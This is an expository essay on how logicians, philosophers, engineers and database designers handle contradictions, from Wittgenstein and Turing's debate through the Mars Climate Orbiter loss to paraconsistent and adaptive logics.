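The dinner is a poor model for the bridge, because whoever draws up the seating plan cannot obey both statutes and so is bound to notice the contradiction. Players would also notice it in another of Wittgenstein's examples, a board game in which a white piece must move by jumping over a black one, because they get stuck when the black piece is at the edge of the board. Turing's clerks never get stuck. One works out the load on a girder by a series of correct steps and sends the figure to the builders, and nobody has any reason to go through another series of correct steps that would give a different figure.

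### Drawing no conclusions from a contradiction

Wittgenstein advised anyone who feared that everything would follow from a contradiction to make it a rule not to draw any conclusions from one. Turing answered that people could still reach any conclusion they liked without going through the contradiction.

In 1977 the philosopher Charles Chihara defended Turing's side with a derivation. Suppose a calculus yields A in one place and not-A in another, and let B be any statement.

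1. A.
2. If not-A, then B. (This follows from line 1.)
3. Not-A.
4. Therefore B. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

"A and not-A" does not appear on any line. Marion and Okada object that getting from line 1 to line 2 requires a rule that is explosion in another form. The derivation fails in several well-studied logics that lack this rule, including the paraconsistent ones. Marion and Okada conclude that Wittgenstein's position is perfectly defensible at this elementary level.

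They are right about the derivation, but the advice has changed. Wittgenstein's rule seems to be to stop on reaching a contradiction, and a clerk who writes line 2 has not reached one yet, so the clerks would need different rules of inference from the start. The drawback is that disjunctive syllogism is also invalid in most logics of this kind.

In some systems, even removing explosion is not enough. In 1942 the logician Haskell Curry published a paradox that leads to any statement without using "not", in a calculus that lets people form a class from any description. Let B be "12 × 12 = 145", and let C be the class of everything that satisfies the description "if it is a member of itself, then B".

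1. Suppose that C is a member of C.
2. Then C satisfies the description, so if C is a member of C, then B.
3. From lines 1 and 2, B.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derived B from the supposition, so without the supposition we have: if C is a member of C, then B.
5. Line 4 is just what the description requires of C, so C is a member of C.
6. From lines 4 and 5, B.

A clerk who had promised to draw no conclusions from contradictions could write out all six lines without breaking the promise. Curry's argument came three years after the lectures, but it supports Turing's remark. To block the argument, people have to restrict which classes can be formed or give up one of the ordinary rules for "if".

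### Whether the calculus can be at fault

Chihara also argued that Wittgenstein had overlooked a way for the bridge to fall. The engineers may have correct data and make no mistakes in their calculations, but still reach invalid conclusions because the logical system they follow is unsound. Chihara wrote that if these engineers rechecked their data and retested their physical theories, they would find everything in order.

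Matthíasson gives two answers on Wittgenstein's behalf. First, if the engineers have a rule against drawing conclusions from contradictions, then anyone who draws one has miscalculated, and a careful check will find the mistake as it would find one in multiplication. Second, suppose the engineers derive "F = ma", the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and on another page "F ≠ ma". If the bridge falls, it falls because "F ≠ ma" is false, and it would also have fallen if they had derived only that. On this account, every contradiction has a false half that causes the damage, so a contradiction is a kind of misdescription, like a wrong natural law.

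The first answer does not help Turing's clerks, who used the ordinary rules and had adopted no special one. They would find no mistake when they checked their work, because they had made none. The second answer seems right but incomplete. Bridges fall when people act on false conclusions, regardless of how they reached them.

But the answer leaves out how far the damage can spread. Unlike a wrong figure for the strength of steel, a contradiction in a calculus with explosion lets the clerks derive any falsehood. It might concern the steel, the width of the river or the number of piers, even if the contradiction involved none of them. This much of Turing's argument survives Matthíasson's reply. Wittgenstein came close to granting it in a later lecture, where he said that if people accept that anything follows from a contradiction, they are left with no calculus, or with "a useless thing resembling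 a calculus".

The clerks could derive any falsehood, but that does not make it likely that they will. Reaching an arbitrary conclusion by explosion requires using both halves of the contradiction in one line of reasoning. The danger therefore depends on how likely people are to use both halves together in the calculations they actually do.

Marion and Okada add an argument from the philosopher Michael Wrigley. Bridges fall even when engineers use mathematics that everyone takes to be consistent, so it is unclear why a fall should count only against an inconsistent calculus. Turing could reply that a consistent calculus gives no protection against strong winds or bad steel, but that an inconsistent one adds a further cause of failure. Their other point is harder to answer. If the engineers do only ordinary arithmetic, and the contradiction lies in a system of logic that somebody has built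 around it, it is hard to see how the contradiction could have anything to do with the fall. Turing himself brought up a system of exactly this sort.

### Frege's system

Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system led to a contradiction, now called Russell's paradox. If R is the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, Frege's rules yield both "R is a member of itself" and "R is not a member of itself". Turing claimed that someone who had learned to multiply in Frege's symbolism could use this paradox to get a wrong answer to a multiplication.

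He was right. Frege's rules permit explosion, so the two statements about R yield 12 × 12 = 145 in a couple of steps.

Wittgenstein thought it "not quite right" to say that Frege might have proved anything, because Frege followed the normal rules of logic and the normal use of words. People do not normally ask whether the word "predicate" is a predicate, so the question that leads to the paradox did not come up. There is much truth in this. Someone multiplying 12 by 12 has no reason to mention R, and they know the answer from school, so they would look for the mistake if they got 145. But then they are protected by their habits and schooling rather than by the calculus. A machine that worked through Frege's derivations one after another would not have these habits, and nobody could check a product that had never been worked out before against a remembered answer.

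Frege's case also shows that earlier results can survive the discovery of a contradiction. Wittgenstein said that Russell found a remedy almost immediately, by ruling out statements about whether a class is a member of itself. Chihara objected that Russell took great pains over the full theory. Marion and Okada reply that Chihara passes over Ernst Zermelo's simpler remedy, which lets mathematicians form a set only by selecting members of an existing set. They also quote the logician Georg Kreisel's remark that Georg Cantor's proofs about infinite sets still stand, although one can embed them in Frege's inconsistent system. Mathematicians could carry such proofs over to a repaired system because the proofs did not depend on the contradiction.

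Marion and Okada mention other quick repairs. For example, the American logician Alonzo Church published a system in 1932, found a contradiction in it and published a revised version the next year. That example is less reassuring than they suggest, because in 1935 Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser, two of Church's students, proved the revised system inconsistent too. Turing, who took his doctorate under Church in 1938, had reason to think that removing one contradiction does not rule out others.

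No bridge depended on Frege's or Church's logic, but the computer scientist Carl Hewitt claims in his message *"Hidden" contradictions* (2013) that inconsistencies are pervasive in large software systems and make "bridges" fall with alarming regularity. He points to a newsgroup on computer risks but describes no particular failure, so he is giving an expert's opinion without counting failures. One failure of this general kind that is recorded in detail involved a spacecraft.

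### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. One team had used English units while the other used metric ones, according to *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, from JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives the details.

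The spacecraft used spinning wheels to keep its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters had to fire occasionally to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification called for newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so if the file gave an impulse as 10, the true figure was 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software used 10.

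The individual errors were small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. In the last week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival the lowest estimate was 110 km. The engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at 80 km. When they later corrected the units and recalculated, they got 57 km.

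The navigation software was consistent but wrong. It had a false premise, that the numbers in the file were in newton-seconds, but nothing else in it need have contradicted this, and it calculated correctly from what it had. The ground system was inconsistent only as a whole, because one program treated the number 10 as 10 pound-seconds and the other treated it as 10 newton-seconds, and no impulse can be both.

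Matthíasson's account fits the case well. The false half of the contradiction did the damage, and it would have done the same damage if every program on the ground had shared the mistake. Explosion played no part, because no program ever reasoned from both assumptions at once. The error was also limited, since it made one quantity too small by a known factor and affected only the results that depended on it. Wittgenstein's own example of a wrong natural law was a wrong coefficient, and here the coefficient was 4.45. The case also differs from Chihara's, in which people correctly follow a faulty calculus. Here the programmers had not followed the specification, and the arithmetic was sound, so a proof that arithmetic is consistent would not have saved the spacecraft.

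The case is harder to reconcile with Wittgenstein's remark that a hidden contradiction is "as good as gold", because the mismatch did harm for months before anyone identified it. The disagreement between the two halves also gave the navigators a chance to find the error, which they would not have had if everyone had made the same mistake. The software on board the spacecraft correctly used metric units, and the spacecraft regularly sent its own figures for the velocity changes to Earth. The navigators did not know it was sending them until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

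The navigators saw other signs. File errors kept them from using the thruster data until April 1999, and within a week of starting they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. They could not easily tell by how much, because they were measuring the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight from Earth and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. Later, the orbits they calculated from speed measurements alone consistently came out closer to Mars than their other calculated orbits, and they did not resolve the difference. They dealt with these conflicts by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies. Shortly before arrival the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but nobody had completed the analysis and tests for one, and the spacecraft followed its programmed course.

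## How limited inference and separated beliefs keep contradictions harmless

Turing's clerks risked deriving arbitrary falsehoods only if they used both halves of a contradiction together. People seldom do that, even without a special logic, because they draw only a few of the conclusions open to them and keep many of their beliefs apart. But when people never consider two beliefs together, they cannot use one to correct the other.

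### What follows and what to infer

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that principles of logic are not rules for changing one's beliefs. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q", but someone who believes both premises should not always come to believe Q. Suppose someone believes that a shop opens on Sundays, and that if it does, its door will be unlocked this afternoon. They then try the door and find it locked. Their two beliefs still imply that the door is unlocked, but it would be absurd to believe that, so they should give up one of the two.

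Implication is a relation between statements that holds without exception, while inference is a change in what somebody believes. When a person's beliefs imply Q, the person can accept Q or drop one of the beliefs, and logic does not determine which. Someone who accepts this distinction can keep explosion, the law that a contradiction implies every statement, and still deny that a contradiction gives anyone a reason to believe that the Moon is made of cheese.

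Harman added in his 1986 book *Change in View* that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences. This helps even with contradictions that nobody has noticed, because the derivation of explosion includes a step such as the one from "the shop opens on Sundays" to "the shop opens on Sundays or the Moon is made of cheese". Anyone who believes the first statement has no use for the weaker second one and would normally never infer it, but a program that derives every consequence it can will eventually do so.

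Harman also thought that people who find a contradiction and cannot tell which belief is wrong may keep all the beliefs involved for the time being, provided they avoid inferences that exploit the conflict. The advice resembles Wittgenstein's, but it is meant for people deciding what to believe and does not change the rules of a calculus. People who follow it avoid absurd conclusions but can still make ordinary mistakes. A traveller who believes both that the last bus leaves at eleven and that it leaves at midnight may sensibly infer from the second belief that half past eleven is early enough, and will miss the bus if it leaves at eleven.

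### Why a complete check is out of reach

In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought it too much to ask even careful people to remove all their contradictions. He required only minimal consistency, the ability to eliminate some but not all of the inconsistencies that arise in one's beliefs. He supported this view with a calculation in his 1986 book, *Minimal Rationality*.

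The simplest complete test for consistency is a truth table. Each line assigns true or false to every basic statement, and the beliefs built from those statements are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. A table for n statements has 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He found that it could not finish the table for 138 independent statements in 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe.

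By current values, a proton is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, and light crosses it in about 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.

2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines

3.5 × 10⁴¹ × 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds ≈ 63 billion years

The check would take more than four times the age of the universe, which is about 13.8 billion years. With these values, even 136 statements are too many. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more, because each added statement doubles the table.

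Truth tables are a crude method, though. Programs called SAT solvers skip most of the lines and often settle problems with many thousands of statements, but nobody knows how to make them fast in every case. Anyone can quickly verify a line on which all the beliefs are true, but finding one can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that an efficient general method would exist only if two classes of problem, P and NP, were the same, and the arguments against that are persuasive but not a proof. Beliefs with "all" and "some" in them are even harder to check. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides every question of what follows from such statements. The calculation therefore supports Cherniak's modest standard, but it doesn't justify ignoring a contradiction between two beliefs that someone is currently thinking about.

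### Caution in acting on conclusions

People can also deliberately limit how far they act on their own arguments. Anna Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, pointed out that many people would behave very oddly if they acted on everything they profess. Someone might stake their life savings on an election because they were "99% confident" of the result. Most people don't, because habit, emotion and imitation, not their theories, guide most of what they do.

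Salamon did not conclude that people should think less. An argument is like a friend who is often wrong, and people can listen to such a friend safely once they know when to discount the advice. The post recommends:

- checking how well habits, customs and theories have each predicted results in the past;
- approaching an important question from several independent angles, and making plans that survive a mistake;
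- distrusting beliefs that swing back and forth with the latest book or conversation;
- comparing an abstract conclusion with what one actually expects to see;
- letting ordinary wishes and feelings have some say against a grand goal.

The post's evidence is anecdotal. Its examples include the early Communists and the Unabomber, a mathematician who killed people for a theory about technology. One reader objected that these people put ideals above their own interests, which differs from putting reasoning above instinct, and the anecdotes cannot settle that objection. Still, the advice has a sound basis, because small doubts add up over a long argument. The advice applies to false premises as much as to contradictions. Habits can also be wrong, and Salamon warned against assuming that tradition is better than one's own model.

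### Nassau Street and the railway

Drawing few conclusions cannot be the whole explanation, since people combine their beliefs all the time. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, used his own mistake about the town of Princeton to show what else protects them. He had believed three things:

1. Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
2. The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
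3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east–west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north–south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees. The third belief, that they are roughly parallel, allows an angle of at most 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true, although any two can.

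Lewis described his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments that came into action in different situations. One fragment contained beliefs 1 and 3, and another contained 2 and 3. He did not believe the three statements joined by "and", and their inconsistency did not lead him to believe everything. Each fragment was consistent, so he could reason within it by classical logic, explosion included, without reaching absurd results. Beliefs 1 and 3 put the railway within 40 degrees of east–west, which implies that it does not run roughly north–south. In the other fragment it does, so he was committed to a statement and its negation, but never in the same fragment.

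On this account, a person believes whatever any single fragment contains or implies. Someone can therefore believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", because A and B may belong to different fragments. The danger is in combining premises from several fragments. Lewis was inclined to think that fragmentation is enough to contain inconsistency and that nobody needs a logic without explosion for this purpose, though he admitted that this view would take "some strenuous defending".

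When the fragments came together, Lewis immediately changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly north-east to south-west. Beliefs 1 and 2 had each been wrong by about 45 degrees, and belief 3 had been right. He could not have learned this from the contradiction alone, since giving up belief 3 would also have restored consistency.

Anyone can explain away any inconsistency by supposing another boundary between fragments, so the account needs independent evidence of where the boundaries are. Cherniak looked for them in the structure of memory. In the psychological model he used, short-term memory holds about six items and loses them in less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. Long-term memory has no practical limit and is organised like a filing system. People can reason only with what they have brought into short-term memory. Someone working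 through a long proof may therefore show that a = b and, some pages later, that b = c, yet be unable to say whether a = c. On this model, the limits of short-term memory restrict how much people infer, and the organisation of long-term memory affects which beliefs they bring together.

### Evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs

In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) retells an everyday example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who had forgotten her wallet at a conference and borrowed money from a friend. With the money in her hand, she looked for her wallet to put it in.

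Systematic evidence is harder to get. People who answer the same question differently on two occasions may be guessing, or may have learned something in between. Earlier research seemed to show that people who believed one conspiracy theory about Princess Diana's death also tended to believe another that contradicted it. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, report that later work traced the correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both theories.

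Sommer and Lombrozo ran two experiments. In the first, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three related questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Half the conditions used this order, so that people answered about whales before being reminded of the general rule, and the other half reversed it. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

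In the first order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reversed order. All participants then saw their three answers together and could change some. In the first order 23% did so, compared with 10.7% in the reversed order. Of the 83 people who revised an answer, about 70% chose one whose revision could reduce an inconsistency.

People might have contradicted themselves only because they had read a question in two ways. The second experiment, with 274 participants, tested this by adding ambiguous sets of questions. One set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who takes the first question to be about species of duck can give seemingly inconsistent answers without really contradicting themselves. Among those who gave inconsistent answers to the ambiguous sets, 87% blamed their reading of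 the question and 8% blamed their answers. For the other sets, 56% blamed their reading and 42% their answers.

Even in the sets intended to reveal conflicting beliefs, more than half of the people with inconsistent answers attributed them to interpretation. Sommer and Lombrozo's most cautious estimate, 8% of the second sample, counts only participants who gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and said their own answers were at fault. The figure comes from a few questions chosen to elicit inconsistent answers, so it doesn't measure how inconsistent people are in general. It does show that ordinary people can hold contradictory beliefs about a subject like whales, where they have nothing to gain by it.

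The results fit less easily with fixed compartments. The three questions about whales and mammals belong to one subject, so a theory that divides beliefs by subject would put the answers in the same fragment, where people should have noticed the conflict. Sommer and Lombrozo prefer a simpler explanation. People compare only the beliefs that are accessible in memory at the same time, so beliefs they haven't compared remain inconsistent. Lewis's account can accommodate this, since he allowed that information might be separated by how a person uses it as well as by how they store it, but a fragment is then little more than whatever the person is thinking about at the time.

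### Microtheories in the Cyc knowledge base

In a computer system, the boundaries between sets of beliefs can be explicit. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense, and its staff wrote everyday knowledge into a database in a formal language. As the database grew, they gave up trying to keep all of it consistent and divided it into microtheories, which are groups of statements that share a subject or a set of assumptions. A microtheory about folklore may include "Dracula is a vampire", while one about biology includes "There are no vampires".

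Every question to Cyc is asked within a microtheory. Cyc answers it using the statements in that microtheory and in the more general ones it inherits. Only the statements available for that question need to be consistent with each other. A general microtheory about time or space can therefore serve both folklore and biology, much as Lewis's third belief belonged to both of his fragments.

Unlike Lewis, Cyc's developers know where the boundaries between microtheories are, because they drew them. But if a microtheory inherits from both folklore and biology, the contradiction about vampires returns. If the developers separate two subjects too strictly, the program cannot answer a question that needs facts from both. Special rules can move a statement from one microtheory to another, but a person has to decide which statements are safe to move.

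### Infinitesimals in the early calculus

Mathematicians worked with a similar division for more than a century. The calculus that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed used infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number, to find the derivative of a function, which is its rate of change at a point. Krause (2025), in *Some Remarks About Going Towards Inconsistencies*, works through the function x², where h is the infinitesimal.

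1. When x increases by h, x² becomes (x + h)² = x² + 2xh + h².
2. The function has therefore increased by 2xh + h².
3. Dividing by h gives the rate of increase, 2x + h.
4. Since h is infinitely small, drop it. The derivative is 2x.

Step 3 divides by h, so h can't be zero, but step 4 treats h as zero. The philosopher George Berkeley made this objection in 1734. He was right about the reasoning, but the answer is still correct. At x = 3 the derivative is 6, and replacing h with a small ordinary number such as 0.01 gives 6.01.

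If mathematicians had used both assumptions freely, they could have proved anything. For example, when h is zero, h × 1 = h × 2, and dividing both sides by h, which step 3 permits, gives 1 = 2. They avoided this by using each assumption only at its own stage.

In 2004 the philosophers Bryson Brown and Graham Priest described this practice as a method, which they called "chunk and permeate". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains, the reasoner divides the assumptions into consistent chunks, draws conclusions in one and passes selected conclusions to another. In the first chunk for x², h is not zero, and steps 1 to 3 yield "the derivative of x² is 2x + h". This statement passes to the second chunk, where h is zero, so the derivative is 2x. Only statements about what a derivative equals may pass, so "h is not zero" stays in the first chunk. Nothing passes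 back either, so neither chunk ever contains a contradiction.

Brown and Priest suggested that Newton's reasoning had this form. One objection is that anyone who believes the conclusion should believe all the premises equally, so there should be an argument that uses them together. On this view, chunk and permeate describes how people discovered the derivative but does not justify the result. The objection has some force, because keeping h = 0 away from the division makes the contradiction harmless but does not explain why the resulting number is the true slope.

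Later mathematicians explained why the old calculus worked. In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy and others replaced infinitesimals with limits. The derivative became the value that 2x + h approaches as h, always an ordinary non-zero number, gets closer to zero. In the twentieth century Abraham Robinson built a consistent theory of infinitesimals, in which h is never zero and the derivative is the ordinary number infinitely close to 2x + h. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Robinson's technique closely parallels Brown and Priest's, because he takes the ordinary part of a result at the point where they move to the second chunk. The old calculus gave true answers because dropping h happened to be a step that a consistent theory could justify.

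### Bohr's atom

Niels Bohr's model of the atom, whose non-radiating orbits conflict with Maxwell's equations, can be treated the same way. Bohr used ordinary mechanics and electrical attraction to calculate the electron's orbits, and a new quantum rule to select the permitted ones. The difference in energy between two permitted orbits then gave the frequency of the light that the atom emits when the electron moves between them. A 2015 paper by Brown and Priest, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bibliography Sorted by Topic*, applies chunk and permeate to this model.

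The philosopher Peter Vickers argued in *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013) that theories of this kind were often consistent as scientists used them. Bohr used some classical laws but explicitly denied that the law of radiation held for an electron in a permitted orbit. If the theory consists only of the assumptions he relied on, it contains no contradiction, and those assumptions don't need to be kept apart. Krause accepts that the contradiction can be disputed but thinks the hypotheses clearly conflict.

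Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the theory. Vickers's reading fits the calculations, and it gives us reason not to call a theory inconsistent just because a textbook lists two clashing principles together. But physicists kept using Maxwell's equations for radio aerials and had no general account of why the equations failed inside the atom. Their wider beliefs were at least in tension until a new theory replaced the orbits.

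### Minsky's case against demanding consistency

If people and sciences do well with contradictions, designers of intelligent machines may be wrong to insist on consistency. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that consistency was not "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". Many of his colleagues were trying to represent common sense as a list of true statements plus general rules of inference, and he expected this to fail.

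One of Minsky's examples is the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. The rule is useful for one or two steps, but applied without limit to a long road where every house is near the next, it implies that the first house is near the last, several kilometres away. People know when to stop. Minsky told of a mathematician who heard that one more logical step would lead his proof into paradox and replied that he would not take that step. Minsky wanted to be able to tell a machine to stop after perhaps three uses of the rule unless it had a good reason to go on. The systems he was criticising had no direct way to accept such an instruction, because a new axiom could add conclusions but never block one.

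Minsky also argued from Gödel's theorem that enforcing consistency limits what a system can do. He thought consistency mattered less than how a thinker handles conflicts and learns from mistakes, and that thinking begins with defective knowledge, which people slowly refine.

The experiments and the calculus show that he was right that consistency is not necessary. His claim that it is undesirable is weaker. Gödel's theorem does limit consistent systems, but a classical system gains nothing by becoming inconsistent, because it can then prove every statement. The rule about nearness calls for control over inference, which a consistent system can also have. Logicians have since designed systems that can withdraw an earlier conclusion when given new information. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, helped develop one of the first.

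McDermott and Minsky discussed the point in an internet newsgroup in January 1991. McDermott suspected that Minsky took inconsistency for a hallmark of inferential power, while he considered it "an unavoidable bug". Minsky replied on 21 January that they did not differ. He agreed that the bug seemed unavoidable and said he had not meant that inconsistency was a virtue in itself. He valued self-reference, a thinker's freedom to reflect on its own thinking. He thought that freedom might be indispensable for good discoveries and therefore worth the risk of mistakes. Frege and Russell had taken that risk, and each failure had led to a new formulation. A machine that stopped every process that came close to self-reference could not think about Gödel's theorems.

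This position is more careful than that of 1974 and easier to defend. But self-reference does not have to cause inconsistency. Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, and nearly all mathematicians take it to be consistent. Contradictions come from particular forms of self-reference, such as the one in Russell's paradox. A designer can allow reflection, expect it to produce some contradictions, and still want to remove the ones that turn up.

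### The cost of keeping beliefs apart

Separation protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Lewis was wrong about both the street and the railway. For as long as he held the three beliefs, he could have discovered that something was wrong, but nothing prompted him to use them together. If he had combined only the first two, he would have expected the street and the railway to cross at a steep angle and could have given a visitor bad directions.

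Separating beliefs can also make people miss what follows from them jointly, even when the beliefs do not conflict. Cherniak's main example is penicillin. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming's discovery, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological theory. This explanation is a reconstruction after the event, and the microbiologists may have had other reasons for not pursuing the idea, but failing to combine known premises is a familiar kind of failure.

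Failing to connect beliefs can cause immediate harm. Cherniak also describes a man who holds a lit match near the opening of a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match is burning, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light, so the belief about ignition does not come to mind.

People cannot compare every belief with every other, because the truth table grows too fast. Johnston argues that people should treat inconsistencies differently according to what depends on them. Someone who picks up contradictory ideas about welding from a lecture, but will never weld anything, has no reason to sort them out. Other conflicts must be resolved before the person can decide what to do. This is sensible advice for conflicts that people have noticed, but the man with the match had not noticed his. He would have needed some reason to think about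 ignition before he looked into the tank.

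## Logics and databases that reason from contradictory information

Separating beliefs protects a reasoner only while contradictory beliefs stay apart. A company database that answers every question from all its records has no such separation, and its records often come from people who disagree. Many logicians have responded by changing the rules of inference to limit what can be inferred from contradictory records. Database researchers have mostly kept classical logic but applied it only to consistent parts of the data.

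### Belnap's four values

*How a computer should think* (Belnap, 1977) proposed a logic for a machine that answers questions using data from several people. Suppose a personnel clerk enters "Ana works in Sales" and a payroll clerk enters "Ana does not work in Sales". By explosion, a classical machine could then derive that Ben works in Sales, even if nobody has entered anything about Ben. Belnap thought a minor inconsistency should not lead to such irrelevant conclusions.

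For each statement, the machine keeps track of whether there is support for it and whether there is support against it. A statement can therefore have four values:

- T (true): there is support for it and none against it.
- F (false): there is support against it and none for it.
- B (both): there is support for it and against it.
- N (neither): there is no support either way.

"Not" swaps support for a statement with support against it. "P and Q" has support for it if both parts do, and support against it if at least one part does. "P or Q" has support for it if at least one part does, and support against it if both parts do. These rules give the following tables.

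| P | not-P |
|---|---|
| T | F |
| B | B |
| N | N |
| F | T |

| P and Q | Q is T | Q is B | Q is N | Q is F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is T | T | B | N | F |
| P is B | B | B | F | F |
| P is N | N | F | N | F |
| P is F | F | F | F | F |

| P or Q | Q is T | Q is B | Q is N | Q is F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is T | T | T | T | T |
| P is B | T | B | T | B |
| P is N | T | T | N | N |
| P is F | T | B | N | F |

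The least obvious entries combine B with N. Suppose the clerks disagree about P, so P is B, and nobody has said anything about Q, so Q is N. One clerk's denial of P is a reason to deny "P and Q", and there is no reason to assert "P and Q" because nobody has asserted Q. The value of "P and Q" is therefore F.

The machine accepts a statement if its value is T or B, because in both cases there is support for it. An argument is valid in this logic if the machine accepts its conclusion whenever it accepts all its premises. Explosion is invalid by this definition. If "Ana works in Sales" has the value B, so does "Ana does not work in Sales", and the machine accepts both. But "Ben works in Sales" still has the value N, so the machine does not accept it. The statement about Ben could have any of the four values, whatever the value of the one about Ana. A user who asks whether Ana and Ben work in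 Sales gets "yes and no" for Ana and "I don't know" for Ben.

Weber and Bell (1994), in *A Note on Paraconsistent Entailment in Machine Learning*, noted that machine-learning researchers were increasingly interested in many-valued logics and had adapted Belnap's four-valued logic to their needs. But four values can be too few when several machines using this logic report to a central server. If one machine reports the value T for a statement and another reports B, a server that records only B loses the information that one machine found no conflict. To keep every combination of reports distinct, the server needs a separate value for each set of Belnap's values, 16 in all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains.

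### Priest's three values

The philosopher Graham Priest published a simpler logic in 1979, called LP for "logic of paradox", with only the values T, F and B. Its tables are Belnap's without the rows and columns for N, and like Belnap's logic, it accepts statements with the value T or B.

The benefit of leaving out N is that LP accepts all the logical truths of classical propositional logic. In Belnap's logic, "P or not-P" has the value N if nobody has said anything about P, so the machine does not accept it. In LP, its value is always T or B. But LP does not allow all the classical inferences. Let P be "Ana works in Sales", with the value B, and let Q be "Ben works in Sales", with the value F.

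1. P or Q. (B or F gives B, so LP accepts this.)
2. Not-P. (The negation of B is B, so LP accepts this.)
3. Therefore Q. (The value is F, so LP does not accept this.)

Disjunctive syllogism is therefore invalid in LP. As in the derivation of explosion, the only support for "P or Q" is P itself.

Modus ponens fails with the same values if "if P then Q" means "not-P or Q", as in classical logic. Many designers of paraconsistent logics therefore add a separate "if". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of relevant logic, whose founders wanted an argument's premises to have some connection in meaning to its conclusion. The "if" of relevant logic obeys modus ponens even when the premises contradict each other.

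### Recovering the lost inferences

Critics object that these logics give up inferences that people need every day. For example, someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or the car, and finds that they are not in the coat, concludes that they are in the car. LP blocks that inference even when the information about the keys is consistent.

One reply, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that classical logic remains correct for consistent subjects such as sudoku puzzles and taxes, much as Newton's physics remains accurate for medium-sized objects. This helps only if the reasoner knows that the subject is consistent, and a large database may contain a conflict that nobody has noticed.

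In adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens began to develop around 1980, a reasoner treats each statement as free of contradiction until they find otherwise. As Meheus (2003) explains in *Inconsistencies and the Dynamics of Science*, the rules of a weak paraconsistent logic always apply, while the other rules of classical logic apply conditionally. When a reasoner uses a conditional rule, they write beside the new line which statements must be free of contradiction. They check these conditions at every later step and withdraw any line whose condition has failed.

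1. Ana or Ben works in Sales.
2. Ana does not work in Sales.
3. The printer is on the first floor or the second.
4. The printer is not on the first floor.
5. Ben works in Sales. (From lines 1 and 2, if nothing contradicts line 2.)
6. The printer is on the second floor. (From lines 3 and 4, if nothing contradicts line 4.)
7. Ana works in Sales.

Line 7 contradicts line 2, so the reasoner withdraws line 5. Line 6 stays, because the contradiction does not involve the printer. Line 7 may come from a new record, or it may be a consequence of the old records that took a while to derive. In the second case, the reasoner has to withdraw a conclusion without any new information about the company.

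This answers the objection, since people lose a classical inference only where a contradiction affects it, but it makes conclusions provisional. Meheus notes that these logics generally lack a positive test, a procedure that would confirm every correct conclusion after finitely many steps, so a reasoner can't always rule out that more work would reveal a contradiction. For nearly all the adaptive logics then available, logicians had at least proved that the order of the steps doesn't affect which conclusions survive in the end.

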